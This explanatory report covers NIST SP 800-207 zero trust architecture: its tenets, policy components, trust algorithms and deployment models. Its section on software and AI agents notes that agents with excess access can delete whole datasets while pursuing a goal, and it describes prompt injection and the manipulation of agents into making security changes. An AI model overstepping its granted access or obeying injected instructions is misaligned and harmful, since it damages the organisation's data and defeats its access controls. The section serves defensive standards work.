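# NIST SP 800-207: the tenets, components and deployment models of zero trust architecture

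## What SP 800-207 is and what its seven tenets require

NIST Special Publication 800-207 is the US government's reference description of zero trust, an approach to computer security in which no person, program or device gets access to anything merely because of where it connects from. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops security standards for federal information systems, published it in August 2020. Scott Rose and Oliver Borchert of NIST wrote it with Stu Mitchell of the firm Stu2Labs and Sean Connelly of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The 59-page document offers principles, a model of the components and some ways of arranging them, and leaves the deployment plan to each organisation.

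### The perimeter and its critics

Perimeter security puts its checks at the edge of an organisation's network. A firewall separates the network from the internet, and staff who prove their identity on the way in can then reach a broad collection of resources. A resource is anything someone might ask to use, such as a database, a service, a printer or computing capacity. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) argue that this approach no longer fits, because an organisation with branch offices, remote staff and several cloud services has no single edge to defend, and an intruder who gets inside can move on unhindered.

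This onward movement is called lateral movement. Suppose an attacker tricks a clerk into giving up a password. If the payroll server, the backup server and the administrators' machines all accept connections from any internal address, the attacker can use the clerk's account to try every one of them. SP 800-207 acknowledges that firewalls still help block attacks from the internet. They are much less useful against an attack that starts inside the network, and they cannot protect a laptop in a hotel or a service that runs in somebody else's cloud.

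The idea of zero trust predates the term. The Defense Information Systems Agency and the Department of Defense published the "black core" strategy, which shifted attention from the perimeter to the security of individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals, publicised "de-perimeterization", which meant placing less trust in network location and relying less on a single static defence around a large stretch of network. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. Federal agencies had their own programmes for restricting data to authorised parties, but the technology of the time mostly limited them to enforcing fixed rules at a few large choke points.

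NIST released a first draft on 23 September 2019, a second on 13 February 2020 and the final text in August 2020. The tenets changed a good deal between versions. The first draft of *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2019) listed six. The second draft (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) added a seventh, on collecting data, and an acknowledgement that an organisation may not meet all of them in full.

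| | September 2019 | February 2020 | August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tenets | six | seven | seven |
| Aim regarding uncertainty in access decisions | "eliminate" | "reduce" | "minimize" |
| Network location (tenet 2) | does not imply trust | does not imply trust | "alone" does not imply trust |
| Unit of access (tenet 3) | connection | session | session |
| Age of the trust evaluation (tenet 3) | "sometime previously" | "sometime previously" | "sometime recently" |
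| Duty towards devices (tenet 5) | keep them in the most secure state possible | the same, as far as practicable | monitor and measure their condition |

Most of these edits replace an absolute aim with one an organisation could achieve. The 2019 draft of SP 800-207 defined the architecture as a way to eliminate uncertainty, but stated a few lines later that uncertainty cannot be totally eliminated. The exception is the change from "previously" to "recently", which tightens the tenet.

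### The definitions and the implicit trust zone

The final text of SP 800-207 describes zero trust as "a collection of concepts and ideas" meant to "minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender treats as compromised. A subject is whatever requests access, usually a combination of a person, an application and a device. Least privilege means that a subject gets only the permissions its task needs, such as reading a file but not deleting it.

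A zero trust architecture (ZTA) is an organisation's cybersecurity plan, built on those concepts, that covers the relationships between components, the planning of workflows and the access policies. The infrastructure and operating rules that result from the plan make up a "zero trust enterprise". Because a ZTA is a plan, nobody can buy one off the shelf, though vendors can sell parts for one. SP 800-207 warns that an organisation cannot move to a ZTA simply by replacing its technology wholesale. The corresponding sentence in the first draft said the opposite, that the transition is impossible *without* wholesale replacement, which may have been a slip.

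In the abstract model, a checkpoint handles every request. Its policy decision point decides whether to grant access, and its policy enforcement point opens or blocks the connection. Behind the checkpoint is the implicit trust zone, where everything is trusted at least to the level established by the last check. SP 800-207 uses an airport as an example. Passengers go through security once and then move around near the gates with crew and airport staff, and everyone in the boarding area is considered trusted. The checkpoint cannot apply further policy to people who have already passed it.

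The implicit trust zone should be as small as possible, and designers shrink it by moving the checkpoint closer to the resource. At an airport, that would mean checking passengers at the door of each aircraft. Some trust remains even past that door, so "zero trust" is best read as no trust based on location alone, rather than no trust at all.

### The seven tenets

SP 800-207 tries to list what a zero trust architecture should contain. Many earlier definitions focused on removing the big firewall, and most of them still ended up describing smaller perimeters.

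Under Tenet 1, all data sources and computing services are resources. Access policy therefore covers the controller that operates a heating system's valves and a small sensor that only reports readings, as well as the personnel database. An organisation may also choose to class personal devices, such as an employee's own phone, as resources if they can reach resources that the organisation owns.

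Tenet 2 requires all communication to be protected wherever it travels, which means ensuring its confidentiality and integrity and authenticating its source. A laptop on the office network has to meet the same security requirements as one on hotel Wi-Fi. The final text added the qualification that location "alone" earns no trust, so location can still be one input among several. SP 800-207 mentions a rule that refuses requests from overseas internet addresses.

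Tenet 3 requires an organisation to grant access to resources one session at a time. The organisation must evaluate its trust in the requester before granting access, and give only the privileges that the task needs. Approval for one resource does not carry over to another, so an employee who has opened the staff calendar still needs separate approval to open the payroll system. The tenet substantially loosens the evaluation requirement by allowing the evaluation to have taken place "sometime recently", rather than directly before the session or transaction.

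Tenet 3's "per-session" access is hard to reconcile with the definition, which calls for "per-request" decisions. A clerk might open the personnel database and read forty records in one session. Tenet 3 allows the system to make a single access decision for all forty, based on a check that may predate the session. The first draft had "per-connection" in the tenet and did not mention requests in the definition. The second draft introduced both "per-session" and "per-request".

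The definition's "per-request" decisions are consistent with Tenet 3's "per-session" access if "request" means a request to open a session with a resource. SP 800-207's description of the components suggests this meaning, since approving a request starts a session. On this reading, the definition rules out a single login that opens everything but has little to do with traffic inside a session. Tenet 6 partly fills this gap by calling for continual monitoring during the session, with a fresh check where policy demands one. Elsewhere, SP 800-207 states that the evaluation of a device's condition "should be continual for as long as the session lasts".

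The protection tenet 3 provides depends on each organisation's own policy, because the tenet doesn't specify how recently a requester must have been checked or how long a session can last. An organisation that checks a user at login and lets the session run all day could still claim to satisfy it. Checking every request might detect an attacker who takes over an open session, which a check made only at login would miss.

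Under Tenet 4, access is determined by dynamic policy, a set of rules that considers the client's identity, the application or service, and the observable state of the device. An accountant with the right password might get in from a fully patched work laptop but be refused on a machine running outdated software. Policy "may include" behaviour, such as a departure from the account's usual pattern, and surrounding conditions, such as reports of an attack in progress, but neither is required. Least privilege also applies to visibility, so ideally a subject cannot see resources it does not need to use.

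Tenet 5 requires the organisation to monitor and measure the integrity and security of every device it owns and of those associated with it. No device is inherently trusted. Devices with known vulnerabilities and devices the organisation does not manage "may be treated differently", but the tenet does not require this. For example, the organisation could refuse all connections from a vulnerable laptop until someone installs the patch, or let an employee's own phone reach email but not financial records. Both drafts had required the organisation to *ensure* that devices were in the most secure state possible, whereas the final version requires it to know what state they are in and leaves the response to policy.

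Tenet 6 makes authentication (proving who is asking) and authorisation (deciding what they may do) a continuing cycle, strictly enforced before access. A user who has been reading a record may have to prove their identity again to change it. The passage of time, a request for a new resource or anomalous activity can also trigger a new check. SP 800-207 calls for an organisation to run systems for managing identities and assets, and to use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof besides a password, for "some or all" resources. It also calls for policy that balances security against availability, usability and cost, which gives an organisation considerable room to check less often.

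Tenet 7, a later addition, requires the organisation to collect as much information as possible about the state of its assets, network and communications, and to use it to improve security. For example, an administrator who sees in the logs that a service account has never used its permission to write to a database can remove that permission. The same records give context to later requests, because a system needs a record of normal behaviour to recognise unusual behaviour.

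SP 800-207 acknowledges that the data collected under tenet 7 can itself become a security risk. Attackers can use stored scans, traffic and metadata to learn how the network is structured and what to attack next. The tool that holds the access policies is nearly as useful to them, because it shows which accounts are worth stealing. The collection also raises privacy concerns, since some of the traffic will contain people's private information. The organisation is supposed to log metadata even for traffic it cannot decrypt.

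SP 800-207 recommends that stores of collected data have the most restrictive access policies of all and be reachable only from designated administrator accounts. For privacy, it says organisations should identify the risks of intercepting and logging traffic, and may need to inform users, educate them and obtain consent through a login page or banner. NIST's separate Privacy Framework can supply a formal process. The security advice is sound as far as it goes, but the privacy advice is weaker. Employees who must click through a banner to start work have little choice about consenting. Neither the tenet nor the privacy advice sets a retention period or names any kind of data that should be left uncollected, so only local policy or the law limits how much "as much as possible" can include.

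### Where the tenets stop

SP 800-207 calls the tenets "the ideal goal" and acknowledges that a given strategy may not fully implement all of them in their purest form. It sets no minimum standard for meeting them, so two organisations can both say they follow it and differ widely in how much they check. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to keep perimeter defences running alongside zero trust for an indefinite period.

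The tenets also do not apply to anonymous public services. A government web page that anyone can read requires no credentials, and the agency that runs it cannot control the condition of visitors' computers. An organisation can set password rules for registered customers and employees' dependants, and offer or require multifactor authentication, but it does not own their devices. It can still monitor patterns of requests. A sudden surge from unknown or long-outdated browsers may be an automated attack, and the organisation could limit requests from those clients. The second draft excluded all public and consumer-facing processes from the tenets, but the final text makes room for users such as these, who have a "special relationship" with the organisation.

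### From guidance to federal requirement

SP 800-207 is a guideline that NIST wrote under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, and it is not binding on its own. It does not change existing mandatory standards, and it applies to national security systems only if the officials responsible for them approve. Private organisations may use it voluntarily.

The White House required federal agencies to move to zero trust. *Executive Order 14028* (Biden, 2021), issued on 12 May 2021, called on the government to improve its defences against persistent and increasingly sophisticated attacks. It gave agency heads 60 days to plan the move, the trade publication FedScoop reported. On 26 January 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, issued memorandum M-22-09, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity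 Principles* (Young, 2022). The memorandum required agencies to name a person in charge within 30 days, submit an implementation plan within 60 days and meet specific goals by the end of fiscal year 2024.

Young arranged the goals under five headings from CISA's maturity model (identity, devices, networks, applications and data) and not under NIST's seven tenets. On several points the memorandum is the stricter of the two:

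- Where tenet 6 accepts multifactor authentication for some resources, Young requires it across the whole agency. Staff, contractors and partners must use forms that resist phishing, which excludes text-message codes and push notifications.
- Where tenet 4 leaves open which facts about a device to consider, agencies must weigh at least one device-level signal alongside the user's identity.
- Where tenet 2 leaves network location as a possible input, agencies may not treat a connection from any particular network as less risky than one from the public internet.

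Even so, the web version of the memorandum, OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy*, sets the modest goal of "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity".

SP 800-207, by Rose and colleagues, has not changed since August 2020. NIST's publication page lists no revision, only an April 2024 planning note about unofficial translations. The federal zero trust requirement has remained in place past its deadline and through a change of administration. A June 2025 executive order amended the 2021 order but kept its focus on zero trust, according to *Executive Order 14028*, a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to the government.

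The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies. Its report, *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that as of August five agencies had addressed the selected OMB and NIST guidance and 17 had not fully done so. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) lists the five as the Departments of Transportation, Labor and Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration. "Adopted" in that headline is too strong, because GAO compared planning documents with guidance, and a complete plan doesn't show that a network is harder for an intruder to cross.

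According to Bracken, 20 agencies had fully developed plans, but only 13 had documented the zero trust maturity of all their high-value assets and high-impact systems. Officials cited limited staffing and funding, among other reasons. GAO made 40 recommendations, including that the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services finish identifying the actors in their IT environments. Tenet 4 depends on that step because an agency cannot write access rules for people and programs it has not yet listed.

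## How an access request is decided and enforced

Three components handle every access request in SP 800-207's model. The policy enforcement point (PEP) sits in the path of the traffic, where it opens, monitors and ends connections. The policy engine (PE) decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access, and logs the decision. The policy administrator (PA) carries out the decision by ordering the PEP to open or close a connection. Together, the PE and PA form the policy decision point (PDP). These components are roles rather than machines, so one product can fill several roles, or several products can share one.

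An employee in human resources (HR) might want to look something up in the personnel database from a work laptop. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) divides what happens into three processes: resource management, session initiation and session management. This guide, NIST SP 1800-35, comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products.

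### Resource management

The first process starts when administrators bring the database online, before the employee makes any request. The system authenticates the database and checks its software and configuration. The database then connects to an enforcement point, and after that nobody can reach it by any other route. An old database that cannot communicate with the enforcement point may need a connector, a proxy between the two.

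The checks continue for as long as the database stays online, whether or not anyone is using it. NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, the web supplement to the guide, leaves their frequency to each organisation's policy. If the database stops meeting that policy, the system can restrict its connection or cut it off. The checks help protect users, who can be harmed by a compromised server.

### Session initiation

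The employee's request then goes through five steps:

1. The employee asks the enforcement point for access to the database and supplies an identity and credentials.
2. The enforcement point forwards them to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine authenticates the employee, looks up what the employee may do, and gathers whatever else the policy requires, such as the state of the laptop.
4. The decision point orders the enforcement point to allow or deny access.
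5. If the order is to allow it, the enforcement point opens a session between the employee and the database.

NIST SP 800-207 describes much the same process. An agent, a small program installed on the laptop, sends the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. If the engine approves, the administrator sets up a channel between the agent and a gateway in front of the database. The setup details may include a network address, a port number and a session key. The agent and the gateway, which together form one enforcement point, then connect and begin exchanging encrypted data.

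The control plane carries messages between the policy engine, the policy administrator and the enforcement points, while a separate data plane carries the personnel records. Laptops and databases have no direct access to the control plane, and only enforcement points operate on both planes. An attacker who takes over the laptop therefore cannot contact the policy engine directly but can still send requests through the enforcement point. The path to the database may not exist until the policy administrator creates it, so a network scan from the laptop may not find the database.

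The analyst firm KuppingerCole argues in *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture* that splitting the decision point into an engine and an administrator adds no value and can create confusion. NIST took the terms "decision point" and "enforcement point" from XACML, an existing access control standard. NIST's "policy administrator" has a similar name to XACML's "policy administration point", where people write and manage the rules, but does a different job.

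Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some implementations may treat the policy engine and policy administrator as a single service, and that some products already did so in 2020. NIST's later account also gives some support to the objection to separating them, since none of its numbered steps mentions the policy administrator. The distinction still helps in working out what went wrong after an attack, because a bad rule makes the engine approve the wrong requests, whereas a compromised administrator can open connections the engine never approved. For someone comparing products, though, KuppingerCole is probably right that one decision point is enough.

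### What the policy engine consults

Rose and colleagues group the engine's information into five inputs.

| Input | What it contains | A question it could answer about the HR request |
|---|---|---|
| Access request | The resource wanted, and details of the software and device making the request | Is the employee using an approved application? |
| Subject database | Accounts, attributes, privileges and sometimes past behaviour | May this employee read personnel records? |
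| Asset database | The known state of each device, for comparison with its observed state | Does the laptop have the expected software and patches? |
| Resource requirements | The minimum conditions for using the resource | Did the employee use multifactor authentication? |
| Threat intelligence | Reports of attacks, malware and newly discovered flaws | Has the laptop tried to contact a server that controls malware? |

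Many systems supply these inputs. An identity management system holds the accounts, a certificate system issues digital credentials, and a diagnostics system tracks each device's patches and vulnerabilities. Activity logs and a security monitoring system provide evidence of possible attacks. SP 800-207 recommends assigning privileges to each person individually, not simply because the person fits a role such as "HR staff". It also recommends that the people responsible for the data and those responsible for the work write the resource requirements together.

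The diagram simplifies the supporting systems. NIST cautions that these are often complex infrastructures rather than plug-ins that answer the decision point in real time. Some also belong to other companies. Rose and colleagues expected threat intelligence to be the only input that an outside service would usually control, but KuppingerCole points out that many organisations also buy identity management as a service. A failure at one of those suppliers could change who gets into the personnel database.

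### Session management

Once the session is open, the enforcement point monitors the employee's activity and reports it to the decision point, which also collects new information from the supporting systems. At intervals set by policy, the decision point has the enforcement point recheck the laptop and ask the employee to authenticate again. The decision point can then let the session continue, limit it or end it. It might end the session because of, for example, a newly reported flaw in the laptop's software, an attempt to gain extra privileges, or a failed login at another resource.

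Encryption complicates the monitoring. An enforcement point in the middle of an encrypted connection cannot read the employee's requests, so it has to be placed next to the laptop or the database, or rely on another system, such as the database itself, to forward readable copies.

Ideally, the enforcement point would wait for a decision on every request within the session. NIST concedes that this may add too much overhead. In most cases, the enforcement point would instead store rules for which requests to allow, and perhaps for when to require another check. An employee who reads forty records would then need one full decision, after which the enforcement point would quickly check each of the forty requests against its stored rules.

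### The trust algorithm

The trust algorithm is the procedure the policy engine uses to turn its inputs into a decision. Rose and colleagues classify these algorithms in two ways.

A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition listed for the resource. A score-based algorithm gives each input a value, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. If the total exceeds the resource's threshold, the policy engine grants access. Otherwise, it can refuse the request or grant reduced access, such as read-only access to a file.

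Trust algorithms also differ in whether they consider a subject's history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request on its own. This is faster but can miss an attack that stays within the subject's permitted role. A contextual algorithm also considers recent behaviour, so the engine must keep a record for every subject and the other components must report what each subject does. Either kind can use criteria or scores. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them.

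SP 800-207 illustrates the difference between contextual and singular algorithms with an HR employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. If the number suddenly exceeds 100, a contextual algorithm may send an alert, since someone could be using the account to copy records. A singular algorithm may not send one, because the employee has permission to open each record. The same applies if an accountant who normally works office hours tries to open the financial system in the middle of the night from an unrecognised location. Here the contextual algorithm may also require stronger proof of identity.

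The case is persuasive, but an alert alone does not stop the copying. A patient thief could also take 1,000 records in 40 working days by opening 25 a day, without exceeding the employee's normal daily number.

The algorithm also has to learn what behaviour is normal. Rose and colleagues expect an initial tuning phase, in which administrators correct settings that wrongly block people. They suggest that a new deployment might at first grant and record most requests, while still blocking obvious threats such as known hostile addresses. This is sensible, but zero trust assumes that an attacker is already on the network. If so, the attacker's activity could be recorded as normal.

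### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from NIST. Suppose the personnel database uses a contextual, score-based algorithm with four inputs, each scored from 0 to 1. Reading a record requires a total of 0.60, and changing one requires 0.75. A thief has the employee's credentials and laptop, and is opening far more records than the employee normally would, from an unusual place.

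| Input | Weight | Thief's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Device | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Behaviour | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Environment | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.69** |

The thief can read records but not change them. Removing behaviour makes the algorithm singular. The other weights become 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 when rescaled to add up to 1, and the total rises to 0.84, so the thief can now change records too. Looking at behaviour therefore protected the records from tampering but not from theft, which only requires reading.

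A criteria-based rule that requires at least 0.5 on every input refuses both actions, because behaviour and environment each fall short. In the weighted score, strong inputs can offset a weak one. Even a behaviour score of zero would only lower the total to 0.67, which is still enough to read. If the other weights kept their proportions, behaviour would need a weight of about 0.32 before this thief lost read access.

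The strict rule can also lock out a legitimate user. An employee who opens 100 records from a hotel the night before an audit may look exactly like the thief. An organisation could combine the two methods by scoring most inputs and setting a fixed minimum for those it cares about most. It would need to know the weights used in the score, which Rose and colleagues note may be part of a vendor's proprietary algorithm.

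### How the mechanism fails

No connection opens without the decision point's approval, so whoever controls it controls access to everything behind it. Rose and colleagues note that an employee who can configure the policy engine could change its rules without permission or disrupt the organisation by mistake. An attacker who compromises the policy administrator could open connections for a device that should not have access, such as a hijacked personal phone. To reduce these risks, they recommend properly configuring and monitoring both components, and logging every configuration change so it can be audited. An audit can help find a malicious rule, but the rule remains in effect until someone finds it. The audit also depends on accurate logs, so the person under suspicion must not be able to edit them.

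An attacker can also stop an entire organisation from working without getting in, by flooding the decision point or enforcement points with traffic. A mistake by the cloud provider that hosts them can have the same effect. SP 800-207 recommends running policy enforcement in a properly secured cloud or replicating it in several locations. It notes that this reduces the risk without eliminating it, and cites Mirai, a network of hijacked devices whose attacks disrupted service for millions of internet users.

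Replication may not help with a partial failure, such as when a policy engine in the cloud keeps running during an attack but cannot reach the enforcement points beside the resources. Because an organisation usually buys its components from several suppliers, one failure can also cause others. In 2020 Rose and colleagues listed the effects of such failures as a subject for future research. An organisation could let enforcement points use stored rules during an outage, but this would give attackers a reason to cause outages.

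Stolen credentials are harder to handle, because every component can work correctly and still let the thief in. NIST's mitigations are multifactor authentication, narrow permissions and a contextual trust algorithm. Narrow permissions limit the damage, since a thief using an HR account cannot open the payment system if the account's owner could not. But SP 800-207 overstates the protection when it claims that zero trust "prevents any compromised accounts or assets from moving laterally". The thief can still reach everything the employee can, and Rose and colleagues admit elsewhere that someone with a valid HR account and an HR laptop may still get into the employee database. They also expect attackers to concentrate on the accounts with the most valuable access and to find ways to steal the second proof of identity too.

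Once the policy engine has approved a session, the policy administrator can issue a token, a piece of data that shows the employee has already passed the checks. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires, so a thief may not need a password. NIST (2026) published final guidelines on 15 September to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

### Software and AI agents

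Some subjects that request access are what SP 800-207 calls non-person entities, such as service accounts, machines and AI agents. Section 5.7 covers AI and other software that manages network security, sometimes working with the policy engine and policy administrator in place of a human. SP 800-207 called the question of how such software should authenticate itself "an open issue".

They worried that automated tools would mistake harmless activity for attacks or miss real attacks, and recommended retuning the tools regularly. KuppingerCole adds that attackers can manipulate machine-learning models into making both kinds of error, and that such attacks already occur in practice.

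An attacker might also use an agent to do something the attacker has no permission to do. A human administrator may need multifactor authentication to change a security rule, while an agent may need only an API key, a fixed string of characters that works for anyone who has it. The attacker could steal the key and impersonate the agent, or trick the agent into making the change. Stronger authentication helps against theft but does little when the agent is tricked, because the request really does come from the agent.

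Organisations now use agents for much more than security. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026 by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes several old mistakes that people are repeating with agents. Users share their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell who did what. Developers give agents long-lived API keys and often leave the keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many agents also have far more access than they need, and can cause damage, such as deleting an entire dataset, while trying different ways to reach a goal.

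Fisher and Galluzzo recommend giving each agent its own identity and short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials, both tied to the person or system that operates it. They warn against relying too heavily on human approval, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. A contextual trust algorithm may also have difficulty judging agents, because an agent that opens ten records one day and ten thousand the next has no normal range like the HR employee's 20 to 30.

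The NCCoE has proposed a project on these problems. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published a draft concept paper in February that would apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations. The project would look at how to:

- distinguish agents from people and manage what each agent may do;
- link an agent to the user on whose behalf it acts;
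- record the agent's actions under its own identity;
- track the prompts and data that influence its decisions.

The standards under consideration include OAuth, which lets a user pass limited permissions to a program, and SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity. The paper lists SP 800-207 among the guidelines NIST will apply. Possible test cases are office assistants, security agents, and agents that write and deploy software. The initial project would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, which are probably harder to control.

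Booth and colleagues ask the public how to apply zero trust to agents and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also ask how to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and how to limit the damage when it succeeds. Prompt injection is a modern form of the trickery that section 5.7 described in 2020.

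The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the NIST blog series on 27 October. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI". The page has a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and the NCCoE invites further feedback on a rolling basis. It has not yet produced a draft project description, and the laboratory demonstration and practice guide are still only planned.

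## Where the enforcement point is placed: approaches and deployment models

An access check protects only what lies behind it, so where the enforcement points sit determines how far an intruder can go after getting past one. SP 800-207 describes three *approaches* to zero trust architecture, which differ mainly in what drives access policy, and four *deployment models*, which differ in where the enforcement point sits. For example, two hospitals could both base policy on staff identity, but one might put a gateway in front of every server and the other a single portal in front of the whole data centre.

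SP 800-207 itself adds to the confusion between approaches and deployment models. Its migration advice mentions choosing between "deployment models" but refers the reader to the section on approaches. The approaches also overlap with placement, because two of the three rely on particular network equipment. Keeping the two classifications separate is still useful, because a product may settle the approach but not the deployment model, or the reverse.

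### The three approaches

Each approach is supposed to implement all seven tenets, and a full solution includes elements of all three approaches. Rose and colleagues expect one approach to suit an organisation best, depending on its existing policies and the work it wants to protect. The others could still work but might require bigger changes to how the organisation operates.

Enhanced identity governance (EIG) bases policy on the subject's identity and assigned attributes. The device and its surroundings can also affect the access granted, so someone on an unfamiliar network might get only part of a dataset. EIG suits organisations that have many visitors or outside devices, and those that use cloud services where they cannot install their own gateway but can control who logs in. It works well with the resource portal model, in which the organisation gets more information about users than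 about their devices.

The main weakness of enhanced identity governance (EIG) is that organisations often use it on an open network, which any device can join before it has permission to use any resource. An attacker's laptop can then scan the network or flood a service with traffic without passing an access check. The organisation has to catch this through monitoring.

Microsegmentation puts each resource, or a small group of related resources, on its own network segment behind an enforcement point, which can be a switch, a router, an advanced firewall or software on the server itself. The approach fits several deployment models, including agent and gateway, but it still needs an identity programme so that the gateways can identify who is requesting access. Its main weakness is upkeep, because the gateways must be adjusted whenever threats or working practices change. Basic firewalls can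 provide some of the same separation, but Rose and colleagues call them "a very poor choice" because they are costly to administer and slow to adapt.

In a software-defined perimeter (SDP), the policy administrator acts as a network controller and sets up paths as the policy engine approves them, often on an overlay, a virtual network that runs on top of the physical one. The usual deployment model is agent and gateway. At a company with a conference centre, visitors could use the internet, but a scan from their laptops would find none of the company's internal services.

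An SDP depends heavily on a complete inventory. Many organisations have "shadow IT", equipment they own but do not manage like the rest. If the access policies omit a forgotten but useful server, a network-based approach may make it unusable.

### The four deployment models

The **device agent and gateway** model splits the enforcement point into an agent on each laptop and a gateway on each resource or directly in front of it. The HR employee's request in the previous section followed this route. The policy administrator closes the channel between the agent and gateway when the work is finished, the session times out or the employee fails to authenticate again. The resource communicates only with its gateway, so the implicit trust zone contains a single resource.

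The model suits organisations that manage their devices well and have servers that can work with a gateway. SP 800-207 also recommends it to organisations that do not want staff using personal devices, since a device without the agent cannot connect. Malware on an approved laptop is harder to stop, because it may be able to misuse a session that the employee opened legitimately. Some agents also send only part of a device's traffic to an enforcement point.

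In the **enclave gateway** model, the gateway sits at the edge of a group of resources, such as a data centre, rather than at each one. Laptops still have agents, and connections open in the same way. The model suits older systems that cannot communicate with a gateway of their own, such as a database with no suitable programming interface. It can also cover a set of small cloud services that together do one job, such as paying salaries.

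The whole enclave is the implicit trust zone. An intruder who takes over one server does not have to pass another enforcement point to reach the others in the enclave, and legitimate users may be able to see resources they have no permission to use. The enclave is a small perimeter with the same weakness as a large one, though it has fewer resources behind it.

In the **resource portal** model, the enforcement point is a single gateway that users connect to directly. The portal passes each request to the decision point and opens a connection if the decision point approves it. The portal can protect one resource or an enclave, and the size of the trust zone varies accordingly. Users' devices don't need an agent, which makes this the most convenient model for personal devices and for projects shared with other organisations.

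In return, the organisation loses visibility into devices, because the portal can examine a laptop only while it is connected and may not be able to monitor it continuously even then. If the laptop picks up malware while disconnected, the organisation has no chance to notice until the user logs in again. Attackers can also find the portal, try to log in and flood it with traffic, so it needs plenty of spare capacity. SP 800-207 suggests browser isolation, which runs the web session in a separate environment, to partly compensate for the lack of control over devices.

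In **application sandboxing**, approved applications run in sealed compartments on the user's device, such as virtual machines or containers. The enforcement point accepts requests from those applications and refuses all others from the device. For example, it refuses a request for personnel records from malware in an unsandboxed email program. On the device, the organisation trusts only the approved applications. The size of the trust zone around the resource depends on the enforcement point's location, which the model does not specify.

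Sandboxing suits organisations that cannot scan the devices their people use. They have to maintain the compartments on every device and keep each application secure, which may take more effort than monitoring the devices. NIST SP 800-207 says only that a sandboxed application "may be protected" from an infected device. This caution is justified because a container relies on the device's operating system, and malware that controls the operating system may be able to read the application's data or record the screen.

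| Model | Installed on the device | Location of the enforcement point | Implicit trust zone | Best suited to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and gateway | Agent | Device, and in front of each resource | One resource | Managed devices and modern servers | Misuse of an approved device |
| Enclave gateway | Agent | Device, and at the edge of a group | The whole group | Old systems and data centres | Movement within the group |
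| Resource portal | Nothing | In front of one resource or a group | One resource or the group | Personal devices and partners | Condition of the device, especially between sessions |
| Application sandboxing | Compartments with approved applications | On premises or in the cloud | Depends on placement | Devices that the organisation cannot scan | Much of what happens elsewhere on the device |

An organisation can use different models for different kinds of work. It can also combine them, for instance by giving modern servers their own gateways and leaving older ones in an enclave.

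### A contractor with a personal laptop

Suppose a contractor needs to use one record system from a personal laptop. The system is in an old data centre that cannot run a gateway on each server.

The agent and gateway model does not work here, because the server cannot have its own gateway and the laptop has no agent. An enclave gateway at the edge of the data centre solves the server problem but still needs an agent on the laptop. SP 800-207 notes, in a passage on collaboration between organisations, that a partner's employees may be asked to install one. But the enclave model also calls for a strong programme for managing devices, and few contractors would want a client to manage their computer. In practice, that rules out the enclave gateway too, unless the organisation lends the contractor a managed laptop.

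Sandboxing could work if the contractor agrees to install an approved application. It offers some protection if the laptop is already infected, but the organisation would have to build and maintain a compartment for a machine it does not control, which is a lot of work for one person and one system.

The resource portal fits best, since it needs no software on the laptop and can sit in front of the data centre. The policy would be based mainly on identity. The organisation could give the contractor an account that opens only the record system, requires a second proof of identity and expires with the contract.

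Malware on the laptop still poses two large risks. It could copy records as the contractor reads them or send its own requests through the open session. Browser isolation can keep files off the laptop, but it does not stop malware from capturing the screen. A compartment would reduce this risk but not remove it.

The other risk is on the server side, and it also applies to sandboxing. If the enforcement point guards the data centre as a whole, everything inside is in the trust zone. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the record system through the contractor's session could then attack the servers next to it. To limit this, the organisation could put the record system on its own network segment, with a firewall that accepts connections only from the portal and blocks the system from reaching its neighbours. This needs one piece of network equipment and no new software on the old servers. The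 best solution therefore combines identity-driven policy, a resource portal and a little microsegmentation.

### Applications made of many small services

Putting a whole private cloud behind one gateway, as SP 800-207 suggests, works less well if an intruder gets in. In a payroll application made of separate notification, lookup and payment services, an attacker who took over the notification service could call the payment service without passing another enforcement point. NIST's SP 800-207A, the September 2023 supplement *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023), fills this gap by moving enforcement to the individual service.

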